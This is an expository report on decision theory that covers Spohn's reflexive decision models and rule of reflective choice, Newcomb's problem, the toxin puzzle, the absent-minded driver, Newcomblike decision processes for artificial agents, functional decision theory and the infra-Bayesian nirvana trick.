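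### Nodes for states of belief and desire

Part of Spohn's answer is that a plan should specify what the agent will do in each state of mind from which she may come to choose. Plans usually link acts to external events instead. For example, the best plan for someone who has lost his glasses is to look in the office if he left them in the office and in the fridge if he left them in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. People respond to what they believe about events, and those beliefs change through forgetting and drinking as well as through observation. Their desires change too.

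His reflexive decision models have nodes for acts and events, as decision trees do. They also have a third kind, drawn as triangles, which he calls decision nodes. This report calls them decision-situation nodes to avoid confusion with choice nodes. Each represents the different states of belief and desire the agent may be in when she decides. At the end of the dinner party, for instance, the guest might be sober or drunk, and each state has its own probabilities and utilities.

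The arrows in these diagrams represent causes, unlike the branches of a decision tree. Spohn requires that each act have exactly one arrow leading to it, from the decision-situation node at which the agent decides on it. Each decision-situation node must lead to one or more acts, which may come much later, as when someone chooses in winter where to spend the summer.

A person can decide twice about the same thing. Spohn's example is a woman who sincerely intends to marry her fiancé and two weeks later decides not to. But he thinks she can't plan to decide twice, because if she expects to decide again, she hasn't yet decided.

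The diagram can now show the difference between sophisticated and resolute choice. If the guest waits until the end of the evening to decide how to get home, the journey home depends on a late node, where she is drunk. If she decides on both journeys before she sets out, both depend on an early node, where she is sober, and the plan worth −30 is available.

The University of Konstanz's *Reflexive Decision & Game Theory*, a summary of a project that Spohn leads, adds that the agent may have to decide when to decide, committing herself early or waiting as long as possible. The model doesn't show whether the guest can decide early. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so if the guest expects to compare the two ways home again over coffee, she hasn't decided by his standard.

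A decision-situation node can also affect things other than the agent's acts. For example, her face may show what she intends. Spohn relies on such effects to analyze Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, and to define what he calls dependency equilibria in games.

### Models inside models

Each possible state of mind is itself a decision problem, so the structure is recursive. In *Strategic Rationality*, a general decision situation has five parts:

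⟨A, X, Δ, P, U⟩.

A contains the agent's present and later acts, and X contains the events. P gives her probabilities, and U gives her utilities. Δ is the set of decision situations she may be in next. Each of these situations has the same five parts, including its own Δ.

Before the party, the guest's Δ has two members: the situation she will be in if she comes by taxi and the one she will be in if she comes by car. If it matters how she fetches the car the next day, the second contains further situations. At the last choice in the model, Δ is empty, so the guest faces an ordinary decision problem. One can solve it by maximizing expected utility and then work backwards.

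Modeling later situations isn't circular, because each contains only situations that come after it. The present situation is harder to model because a reflexive model has a node for the agent's current state of mind, and the whole model is also supposed to describe that state. The model therefore seems to have to contain itself.

Spohn avoids this by letting the node stand for a smaller model, made by deleting the present decision-situation node from the full model and keeping everything else that bears on the choice. The full model adds only the agent's certainty that she is in this state and what follows from it, such as a prediction of her present act. These additions don't affect which act is best, so Spohn can keep his rule against assigning probabilities to present acts.

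Computer scientists have a similar way of putting models inside models. An influence diagram represents a decision problem with separate nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities, and it can be expanded into a tree. In *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, Gal and Pfeffer (2014) connect many of these diagrams into a network. Each diagram is a mental model, which is a description of the problem that an agent may be using to make its decision. An agent can be uncertain which model another agent is using, and one agent's model can refer to models of other agents.

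Gal and Pfeffer designed these networks for programs that deal with people and other programs, any of which may not choose rationally. For each decision, they distinguish the best strategy given the agent's beliefs from the strategy the agent will actually follow. In their main example, two baseball managers, Alice and Bob, have each received advice from experts. Each thinks the other will follow the advice with probability 0.7 and work out the best response with probability 0.3. To find Bob's best response, Alice needs to know what he believes about her, which includes what he thinks she believes about him. The network allows this cycle, and the solution is an equilibrium in which each manager's best strategy is correct given how that manager expects the other to behave.

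An agent in such a network can also model itself. The scholar could have one diagram for today's choice and two for next month's. In one of the later two, she does what is best and writes the review, and in the other she puts it off, as is her habit. If she gives the diagram in which she writes a low probability, she should decline today, even though writing would still be her best strategy next month if she accepted. The network thus includes both the actualist's forecast of what she would do and the possibilist's verdict on what she should do once she has accepted.

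However, an agent's models of itself must not form a cycle. Suppose the scholar's forecast that she will write came entirely from a model of herself, and that model took its forecast from the forecast she started with. If p is the probability that she writes, she learns only that p = p, which is true of every number from zero to one. Alice and Bob, by contrast, have separate aims that give each of them something to respond to. A chain of self-models that leads back to its beginning may contain nothing that determines what the agent will do, so the chain has to end in a model that describes the agent's behaviour without referring back to the others.

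### Spohn's rule of reflective choice

A reflexive model still needs a rule for choosing. In 2012 Spohn wrote that he didn't know the right rule and thought nobody did. In *Reflective choice* (2025), he proposes one that uses the agent's own assessment of how favourable the changes she foresees would be.

*Application for a Koselleck Projekt* criticizes existing approaches for breaking a person up into stages that each pursue their own interests. Real people try to integrate their different points of view, partly by ranking them. Most people think that learning improves their position as decision-makers and that forgetting or brainwashing worsens it. Ageing may do either, or neither. The ranking is subjective and can leave some states of mind unranked.

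*Strategic Rationality* contains an earlier, fully worked-out rule of this kind. The agent reasons as follows:

1. For each situation she may be in next, she works out which plan will look best to her there. She expects to follow that plan.
2. She asks which situation she would have reached instead if she had avoided every unfavourable change and taken every favourable change within her reach. Spohn calls this the positive counterpart. If a favourable change could turn out in several ways, as an observation can, she averages over them.
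3. She evaluates the plan she expects to follow by the beliefs and desires of the positive counterpart, which may differ from those she will really have.
4. She weights these values by the probabilities of the situations and chooses the act with the highest total.

In symbols, the value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · EUᵢⱼ(sᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probability that the act leads to situation i, and sᵢ is the plan she will follow there. EUᵢⱼ(sᵢ) is the expected utility of that plan from the jth superior point of view she could have reached instead, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of reaching it.

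The guest regards getting drunk as an unfavourable change in her judgment, so the positive counterpart of her drunken state is her sober one. Driving both ways is worth −50 from her sober state, and taking a taxi both ways is worth −40, so she takes the taxi, as she would under sophisticated choice.

The two rules can differ when a change of taste is favourable. Spohn mentions people who become connoisseurs of wine. Suppose someone can take a wine course at a cost of 2. With her present taste, after allowing for the price, a cheap bottle is worth 4 to her and a fine one 3. With a trained taste, the cheap bottle would be worth 1 and the fine one 9. She will buy cheap wine if she skips the course and fine wine if she takes it:

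| | Judged by present taste | Judged by trained taste |
|---|---|---|
| No course, cheap wine | 4 | 1 |
| Course, then fine wine | 3 − 2 = 1 | 9 − 2 = 7 |

Under sophisticated choice, she uses her present taste, which values skipping the course at 4 and taking it at 1, so she skips it. Under Spohn's rule, her choice depends on how she ranks the two tastes. If she regards the trained taste as superior, she judges both plans by it, because she could acquire it even if she decides not to. That taste values skipping the course at 1 and taking it at 7, so she takes it. If she regards a taste for expensive wine as a kind of addiction, she judges both plans by her present taste and skips the course.

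### Can one tree need two solutions?

Besides such examples, Spohn has a more general argument against sophisticated choice. He argues that no rule can be right if it uses only a tree and the agent's probabilities and utilities at each choice node, because two problems can share all of these and still call for different choices. He gives two pairs of problems to show this.

In one, a patient may have a disease. In the other, a traveller's train may leave at 8 or at 11. The utilities are the same:

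| | Ill, or the train leaves at 8 | Healthy, or the train leaves at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the treatment, or goes early | 2 | −2 |
| Has no treatment, or goes late | −10 | 2 |

The patient is ill with probability 0.5 and healthy with probability 0.5, so treatment is worth 0 and no treatment is worth −4. With probability 0.25 a test would show that she is ill, with probability 0.25 it would show that she is healthy, and otherwise it would reveal nothing. Testing is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so she should take the test.

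The traveller can write down the two possible departure times. If she doesn't, there is a 0.5 chance that she will still remember both in the morning. Otherwise she will remember only one, equally likely to be either, and be certain of it. Spohn gives this problem the same tree as the patient's, with forgetting in place of testing. The tree then favours not writing the times down, although writing them down is obviously sensible.

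However, the probabilities in Spohn's tree don't fit the story. The tree gives probability zero to the traveller remembering only 11 when the train leaves at 8. If she forgets one of the times, it is always the incorrect one, so she can safely rely on what she remembers. Spohn admits that forgetting doesn't usually work like this.

Suppose instead that what she forgets has nothing to do with when the train leaves. If she remembers only 11, she goes late, which is worth −4 by her present probabilities. In every other case she goes early, which is worth 0. Failing to write the times down is then worth 0.25 × (−4) = −1, so a sophisticated chooser would write them down, without needing to rank states of mind.

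The same is true of many changes in belief. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle says, roughly, that an agent's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after learning more, so that her present opinions already take account of what she may learn. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes. An agent can use her present probabilities to evaluate whatever she will do if they correctly describe how her later beliefs will be related to the facts.

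Spohn's other two examples involve changes of taste and raise a harder question. In the evening, someone reads a beautiful brochure and wants to book a holiday for €3,000. She can commit herself to booking it in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether she still wants to go. Someone else is about to walk down a street of persistent hawkers and doesn't want their €20 souvenirs. She can close her mind to them or listen, and if she listens, they may talk her into buying one.

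The reader of the holiday brochure and the tourist facing the hawkers can each protect a preference or expose it to an even chance of reversal. If getting what she now prefers is worth 1 and the alternative 0, then by her present standards protecting the preference is worth 1 and exposing it 0.5. Under sophisticated choice, both should therefore protect it. Spohn thinks it can be sensible to sleep on the holiday but ignore the hawkers, because the reader trusts her judgment more after a night's sleep, whereas the tourist trusts hers less after a sales pitch.

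One could reply that the reader is uncertain how much she would enjoy the holiday. Her feelings in the morning would be evidence about this, so her tree should include that uncertainty and would no longer match the tourist's. Spohn accepts that a finer model may separate any given pair of stories, but he expects new pairs to turn up. The wine course example supports him. The drinker may know exactly how much she would enjoy each bottle before and after the course and still have to decide which taste to judge by, which no further fact about wine or her enjoyment would settle.

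Spohn's rule depends on a ranking that it doesn't justify. A guest who thought that drink improved her judgment would value driving both ways at −5, and under the rule she should take the car. Spohn says he doesn't know whether such rankings can be rational or irrational. The averaging in step 2 is also a problem when the superior points of view involve different tastes. Utilities have no natural unit, so averaging a wine lover's utilities with a music lover's requires a common scale, even if both are possible versions of the same person.

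The full structure is also enormous. If each situation can lead to only three others, ten further stages produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, final situations, not counting any positive counterparts. Spohn doubts that anyone has ever thought about their situation this way, and defends the general rule mainly because it unifies simple cases. To use the rule, an agent would also have to describe the states of mind in which she might later make decisions. Spohn includes acquiring new concepts among the changes she should plan for, but she can't describe in advance a state of mind that contains an idea she has never had.

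## Problems in which others respond to how the agent decides

An editor sends the best books to scholars who he thinks would finish a review even if more interesting work came up. Two scholars have written equally good reviews, and neither has ever had to turn down more interesting work to finish one. He sends the next good book to only one of them because he believes the other would drop it for a better offer. His choice depends on what each scholar would do at a choice node that neither has reached.

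An observer could draw a correct tree for either scholar, with a high chance of getting the book in one tree and a low chance in the other. But a scholar couldn't use her own tree to decide how to treat better offers, because its probabilities are correct only for the plan she already has. Her problem is policy-dependent, meaning that its probabilities or payoffs depend on her plan or way of deciding, and not only on the acts she performs.

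Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give a precise definition. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by acting. It has five parts,

⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩.

The standard model of a decision process has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a function T that gives the next state, a function R that gives the reward, and a discount γ on later rewards. T and R depend on the states and the action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they also depend directly on the agent's policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Bell and colleagues define T and R even for actions that π never takes, so we can ask what would happen if an agent with a careful policy took one careless action.

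The main example is a self-driving car. Suppose a company tests a car by having it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. The company will probably find that careful driving prevents many accidents and adds little time to journeys. But once people know that cars of this type always drive carefully, other drivers cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer. The trial didn't reveal this delay because it measured careful acts under a mixed policy rather than a policy of always driving carefully.

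Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem makes the difference exact. The predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes the closed box alone. Taking that box alone is worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5. So whatever her policy is, taking both is better by 5. The policy as a whole is worth

p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when she always takes the closed box alone. Backward induction compares acts while holding everything else fixed, so it picks the act that belongs to the worst policy.

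Randomizing can also help. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death has already gone to the one where he predicts she will be. She gets 10 if she is in the other city. If Death knows only that she will stay in Damascus with probability d, and chooses his city with the same probabilities, her policy is worth 20d(1 − d). That is 5 if she tosses a fair coin and 0 if she is certain which city she will be in. In an ordinary tree whose agent remembers her past, a randomized plan is worth an average of the plans it mixes, so it can't be worth more than the best of them.

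One could treat such problems as games in which the agent announces her strategy and the others respond. But game theorists usually assume that the others choose the response that is best for them. Drivers who bully a cautious car may instead act on habit or a crude idea of what the car will do, and the definition of a Newcomblike decision process allows any reaction.

### Two trees for Newcomb's problem

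Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whether the agent takes the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). If the tree begins with the prediction, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, whether or not the million is in the closed box.

This tree does not include the predictor's accuracy. The probability of the million at the root should be 0.9 for someone who will one-box and 0.1 for someone who will two-box, so any single number is wrong for at least one of them.

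The tree can instead begin with the agent settling how she will choose. The prediction comes next, and then she does what she has settled on:

| Settles on | Million there | Closed box empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.9 × 1,000,000 | 0.1 × 0 | 900,000 |
| Two-boxing | 0.1 × 1,001,000 | 0.9 × 1,000 | 101,000 |

This is an ordinary decision tree, because the chance of the million now depends on a branch that precedes it. Bell and colleagues accept that the problem is ordinary if the predictor has a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize in a way the predictor can't foresee. They prefer their own version for artificial agents, which can at least behave pseudo-randomly while someone with access to their code predicts the probabilities of their actions.

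With these amounts of money, settling on one-boxing is better as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) argue in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that problems of this kind are therefore fairly common. Employers guess whether their employees are trustworthy and spouses guess whether their partners are faithful, and they often guess much better than chance.

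The larger figure of $900,000 assumes that the agent decides before the prediction and has no choice left afterwards. If we add a choice node after the prediction, two-boxing is again better by $1,000 at that node. A sophisticated agent will expect to two-box whatever she has resolved, and if the predictor expects the same, her resolution gains her nothing. A resolute agent can still get the $900,000.

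An additional option can hurt an agent when others respond to how she decides. It can't in an ordinary tree if she maximizes expected utility and sticks to her preferences, because she can always ignore it. In Newcomb's problem, however, if the open box weren't there, the agent could only take the closed one, and the predictor would fill it. *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, by the economist John Geanakoplos, connects this with the well-known fact that giving a player in a game another attractive option, even one that is better whatever the others do, may leave him worse off.

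### Are one-boxers and two-boxers playing different games?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the two sides disagree because the story describes two different games. Benford had worked with the physicist William Newcomb, who invented the problem and said that he would just take the closed box. Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Write y for the agent's choice and g for the prediction. Fearful divides up their joint probability as

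P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y).

The predictor controls how the prediction depends on the choice, P(g | y), and the agent controls P(y). If the predictor makes the two match, she should one-box. Realist divides it up as

P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g).

Here the predictor controls P(g). The agent controls P(y | g), which must be the same for both predictions because she doesn't know which one he has made. She should then two-box, whatever P(g) is.

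Both equations are true of any probabilities, so the difference is in which probabilities the agent and the predictor are each free to set. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two arrangements are incompatible. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide. If Realist is right, she one-boxes half the time after either prediction. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time for each choice, she one-boxes 90% of the time when he predicted it and 10% of the time when he didn't. She can make her choice independent of his prediction only by always choosing the same way. So if the predictor can guarantee his accuracy, the agent isn't free to set her probability of one-boxing after each prediction.

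On this view, Newcomb's question has an obvious answer once someone specifies which game the agent is playing, and no answer until then. The order of events does not matter. If the predictor acts after the agent has chosen and can observe her, Fearful worries that he will see her choice, while Realist assumes that she can hide it from him completely. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) similarly concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational but make opposite assumptions about whether the prediction would have been different if the agent had chosen differently.

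Wolpert and Benford also call the predictor's accuracy a red herring. The two games do conflict at almost any accuracy, but accuracy still matters within Fearful's game, where one-boxing is the better choice only if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

A two-boxer can object that the story isn't ambiguous. The predictor acts first, and the agent can't change what he has done. His 90% success rate describes his record, and nothing in the story guarantees that he would be as accurate whatever she did, so she is playing Realist's game. A one-boxer can also object, using a result in one of Wolpert and Benford's own notes. If the accuracy is fixed, the agent can still choose either option with certainty, and one-boxing pays more. Their proof shows exactly where the two sides differ, but both sides can accept it without resolving their disagreement.

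Their claim to have avoided the notion of cause is also doubtful. Which probabilities an agent can set seems to depend on what her choice can influence. Neither game includes a third possibility, that something earlier influences both the choice and the prediction.

Some philosophers think there is no game. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that the circumstances supposed to define the problem generate a regress, so nobody can set it up. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, draws a tree in which the predictor's nodes contain a copy of the agent's choice node, since the predictor is working out what she will do there. Slezak compares the problem to the liar paradox because the agent tries to choose the opposite of what the predictor predicts. Since the predictor predicts whatever she chooses, she is trying to choose the opposite of what she chooses.

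This is a good description of someone who wants to outwit the predictor, but neither one-boxers nor two-boxers need to want that. Someone who always takes both boxes isn't trying to do the opposite of what the predictor expects, and a predictor who expects her to take both is right. The copy inside Slezak's tree is also unnecessary for most purposes, because the agent needs only the probability of each prediction, not the reasoning behind it.

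### A decision that causes both the act and the prediction

Spohn took both boxes for decades. He still calls himself a causal decision theorist, but he now thinks that causal decision theorists should one-box. His argument depends on what causes what, which he represents with graphs whose arrows stand for causes. In each of the following graphs, the act and the prediction together determine how much money she gets:

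| Graph | Other arrows | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal graph | None | Both boxes |
| Ellery Eells's graph (1982) | Unknown cause → decision → act; unknown cause → prediction | Both boxes |
| Spohn's graph | Decision → act; decision → prediction | Closed box alone |

Eells reasoned that if neither the act nor the prediction causes the other, something else must cause both. This common cause can influence the act only through the beliefs and desires on which the agent bases her decision. Since she knows those beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the common cause or the prediction, so she may as well take both boxes.

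Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause. He compares two imaginary cases. In the first, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, so someone with the desire may as well smoke. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer, though not through smoking. Spohn says a rational person in this case wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. In his version of Newcomb's problem, deciding to two-box resembles having the harmful desire.

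The decision is a decision-situation node, which ordinary graphs leave out. If we remove it from Spohn's graph, we still have to show that the act and the prediction had a common cause. Spohn does this with a "shadow arrow" from the act to the prediction. The prediction comes first, but he denies that the arrow represents backward causation. The arrow can't run from the prediction to the act, because the agent's own model has no arrows leading to her present act. The graph with the shadow arrow corresponds to the tree that begins with the agent settling how to choose, in which one-boxing is worth $900,000.

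Spohn thinks his case is even clearer in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A "cerebroscope" reads her intention, and the money depends only on the reading, so she can be paid without drinking anything. But she knows that at noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't sincerely intend to.

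Suppose the illness is as bad for her as losing $500. If she decides at noon, nothing she does can affect the reading, and not drinking is better by $500. If she really decides before midnight, her decision causes both the reading and the act. Deciding to drink is then worth $9,500 and deciding not to is worth nothing. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be worth $10,000, but Spohn holds that she can't decide on that, because she hasn't really decided if she expects to reconsider at noon.

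The obvious objection is that the agent in Newcomb's problem cannot decide that early. The scientist asks for an early decision, but Newcomb's agent first hears of the boxes when she is standing in front of them, long after the predictor has made his prediction. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along without having thought about it, and discovers this by deliberating. People have many beliefs of this kind. Most, for example, already believe that there are no polar bears in the African wild, though few have ever considered the question. The predictor could have noticed the agent's consistent rationality long before she heard of the boxes.

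Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem. It also makes it hard for the agent to know which graph is correct. If she was already committed to one-boxing, his graph describes her, and she will one-box anyway. If she wasn't, the ordinary causal graph applies, and she can't make his graph correct by choosing according to it, because a decision she makes now comes too late to influence the prediction.

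Simon Burgess suggests a way around this, along the lines of committing to one-boxing while the predictor is looking and then taking both boxes. Slezak rejects the suggestion, arguing that a reliable predictor would base his prediction on the brain state that actually determines the choice. Spohn agrees that the predictor could tell real commitment from apparent commitment.

Slezak also describes an experiment that would make the early decision less mysterious. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding to act. In that interval, a computer connected to them could fill the closed box or leave it empty, provided the signal differed between one-boxing and two-boxing. The decision could then cause the prediction even though the agent first thought about the boxes a minute before, because her decision would have begun before she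 was aware of it.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent can also face something like Newcomb's problem without a predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the example of an absent-minded driver who is planning his drive home along a road with two exits. The first exit leads somewhere bad (worth 0), and the second leads home (worth 4). If he misses both, he has to spend the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

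The tree has two choice nodes in one information set, so his plan must name the same option at both. If he plans to exit, he always leaves at the first exit and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he gets 1. But he can do better by continuing with probability p each time he comes to an exit. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and reaches the motel if he continues twice, so this plan is worth

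4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The value is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. The driver has to toss a fresh coin at each exit, because a single coin tossed before he sets out would only mix a plan worth 0 with a plan worth 1.

Suppose he planned to continue for certain and has reached an exit. His plan takes him past both exits, so he may think it equally likely that he is at either. Exiting now is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing as planned is worth 1. He has learned nothing he didn't expect and his preferences are the same, yet he wants to change his plan. But if he reflects that he would have reasoned the same way at the first exit, he must conclude that he is still there, and then he should continue.

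The plan with p = 2/3 seems to have the same defect. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so when he finds himself at an exit, he may give probability 3/5 to its being the first. If he could now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, its value would be

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. But a driver who always used 1/3 would average only 1.

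In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any inconsistency. At an exit, the driver chooses only what to do at that exit. He cannot control what he does at the other one, so he should take it as given. Suppose he will continue there with probability 2/3. If he is at the first exit, continuing has an expected payoff of 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he is at the second, it pays 1. The probability that he is at the first exit is 0.6, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Since these are equal, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

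This defends the best plan, but the driver couldn't have found it by comparing acts at an exit, because he needed the plan to work out how likely he was to be at each exit, and he needed those probabilities to compare the acts. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* concludes that information sets and plans need careful interpretation when agents forget. A plan's entry for an information set usually determines one act. Here, one path goes through the set twice, so the entry determines two acts, and also how often he gets to perform the second. The tree doesn't show whether a driver who changes his mind at one exit changes it for both. Many definitions of information sets exclude such cases by requiring that no path enter the same set twice.

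Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* groups the driver's problem with Newcomb's, since his inability to remember whether he has passed the first exit is enough to correlate his two choices. The fixed parts of his decision tree (the exits, their order and their payoffs) are correct and complete. Before setting out, he can use the tree to choose a rule for the whole journey, but he can't solve it by working backward from the end.

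### Choosing whole plans

The driver's solution suggests a general repair, which is to have the agent choose once, at the root, among complete plans, including randomized ones. Each branch leads to chance nodes whose probabilities depend on the plan chosen. Backward induction then has only one choice node to evaluate, so it can't compare acts while wrongly holding other people's responses fixed. Any policy-dependent problem can take this form if each plan produces definite probabilities.

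The agent needs to know how others would respond to every plan, including ones that no one has ever tried. The number of plans also grows quickly, and twenty choice nodes with two options each give more than a million plans that don't involve randomizing. The agent must also be able to carry out the plan she chooses, which brings back the dispute over resolute choice. Suppose the closed box is made of glass, and the predictor fills it only if he expects her to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees the million. The best plan is to leave the $1,000, but once she sees the million, she has nothing to gain by doing so.

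A list of plans is also insufficient when other people respond to the agent's reasons. In a case Haim Gaifman described in 1983, Adam is about to play checkers for $100, and his opponent has promised him a further $1,000 if he plays irrationally. Suppose Adam plays to lose. If this earns the $1,000, it was the sensible thing to do, so it can't earn the $1,000. If it doesn't earn the $1,000, he has given up $100 for nothing, which is irrational, so he should get the $1,000. Nobody can assign a payoff to the branch "play to lose" without first defining "irrationally" in a way that doesn't depend on that payoff.

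### Theories for an agent inside its environment

Everitt and colleagues keep the step-by-step structure of a tree. They are interested in artificial agents whose environment contains information about them, perhaps including their source code. They represent this information as a hidden state s, which can influence both what the agent does and what it observes. At each step the agent predicts its next observation e from its history h and a possible action a. The causal version of their theory uses

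Σ P(s | h) · P(e | s, h, a),

so the action is not evidence about the hidden state. The action-evidential version replaces P(s | h) with P(s | h, a). The policy-evidential version uses everything the agent plans to do from now on as evidence about s. They show that a policy-causal version would be the same as the causal one, because an agent that treats its actions as interventions learns nothing from planning them.

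They compare the three in Newcomb's problem and in a problem about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause the infection, but it is evidence of having it. In longer versions of the problems, the agent has another choice to make first:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
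| Can first sign a contract against two-boxing | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Can first look in the closed box | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent, both boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't stroke it | Doesn't stroke it | Strokes it |
| Can first see a doctor, then may meet a kitten | Sees doctor, doesn't stroke it | No doctor, doesn't stroke it | Sees doctor, strokes it |

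The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs it, as long as the predictor hasn't acted yet, to make itself take only one box, which the evidential agents do without a contract. But the evidential agents decline to look in the box even when looking is free, because they would then take both. The policy-evidential agent does worst in the parasite problem. It reflects at the outset that it wouldn't stroke a kitten if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and doesn't see the doctor.

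Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility an agent following it gets, and conclude that none of the three is satisfactory. The causal agent does badly in the Newcomb problems, and the evidential agents do badly in the problem with the kitten.

All three theories need a model in which every action has positive probability in every hidden state, since the agent couldn't otherwise treat the action as evidence. The causal theory also needs someone to decide what belongs in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that one can move all the uncertainty out of the hidden state without changing the probability of any observable history. The action-evidential and policy-evidential agents then behave as before, but the causal agent behaves like the action-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty to put in the hidden state.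 Their graphs also leave out logical connections. If an agent plays against a copy of its own program, the copy will do whatever the agent does, though neither causes the other's act.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, is built around such logical connections. An agent's choice is the output of a function, roughly a rule for turning a situation into an act. Other things, such as a copy of the agent or a predictor's detailed model of her, may compute the same function. The theory evaluates each option by supposing that the function outputs that option wherever something computes it.

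If the predictor simulates the agent, supposing that her decision function outputs "one box" means supposing that the simulation one-boxed too, so she should one-box. She should also leave the $1,000 when the closed box is made of glass. But she should stroke the kitten, because the parasite doesn't compute her decision function. The absent-minded driver applies the same function at both exits, so he should choose one p for both, which gives 2/3. These choices get the most utility in each problem, including those where causal and evidential theorists do badly.

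To apply the theory, an agent has to know what computes her function, and this is often unclear. The philosopher William MacAskill raised this objection in 2019, using the example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. He might be right as often as a predictor who simulates people, but he isn't computing anyone's decision function, so on this theory a Scot should take both boxes. If he bases his prediction on more and more facts about how she thinks, at some point he will count as computing her function. She should then suddenly switch to taking one box, even if his accuracy hasn't changed.

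A function also has only one output for a given input, so to evaluate the option she won't take, the agent has to suppose something mathematically impossible and work out what else would then be true. Yudkowsky and Soares assume this can be done, but they give no general method for doing it.

### The nirvana trick

Vanessa Kosoy's nirvana trick avoids such suppositions. It is part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice that she developed with Alexander Appel. In this theory, an agent may consider a set of possible environments without assigning them probabilities. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set.

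The trick replaces one policy-dependent problem with a set of ordinary trees, one for each plan. In the tree for a given plan, everybody responds as they would to someone who has that plan, whatever the agent really does. If she does something that the plan excludes, she goes to "nirvana" and gets an infinite reward. With the 90% predictor, the results are these:

| What the agent does | Tree for one-boxing | Tree for two-boxing | Worst result |
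|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the closed box alone | 900,000 | ∞ | 900,000 |
| Takes both boxes | ∞ | 101,000 | 101,000 |

Each tree has fixed probabilities and payoffs. The infinite rewards are only a device for excluding the wrong trees, since a plan's worst result can't come from a tree that rewards the agent for departing from the plan it was built for. That leaves only the tree for her actual plan, so comparing worst results is equivalent to comparing whole plans. The agent doesn't need to know what computes her decision function or what would follow from a mathematical impossibility.

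She still needs to know how others would respond to each plan, as she did when choosing whole plans directly. The basic form of the trick also fails if her departure from a plan might never show in what she does. In the glass box example with a predictor who is never wrong, one plan is to leave the $1,000 if she sees the million, and otherwise take both boxes. The other is to take both in any case. In the tree for the second plan, the glass box is empty. Someone with the first plan also takes both boxes there, and gets $1,000 without doing anything the second plan excludes. Her worst result is therefore $1,000, the same as for someone who always takes both, although the first plan would actually get her the million.

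Making the predictor slightly unreliable solves this problem. If he fills the box by mistake one time in a hundred, someone with the first plan will sometimes see the million in the tree for the second plan. She then leaves the $1,000 behind and reaches nirvana. Even a small chance of that infinite reward gives the first plan infinite expected value in that tree, so its lowest expected value is now the $990,010 it gets in its own tree. The second plan's lowest is $11,000.

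Plans that involve randomizing are harder to tell apart, because an agent who tosses a coin may do anything that either outcome allows. If Newcomb's predictor responds to the exact probability with which the agent one-boxes, the set needs a tree for the plan of tossing a fair coin. In that tree, an agent who always one-boxes does nothing that a coin-tosser couldn't have done, so she is never rewarded for departing from the plan and has only the coin-tosser's smaller chance of finding the million.

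## Deliberation that changes its own probabilities

While an agent deliberates, she learns which way she is leaning. If someone has predicted her choice, her leaning is evidence about what that person has done. Her probabilities may then shift before she acts and change which option looks best.

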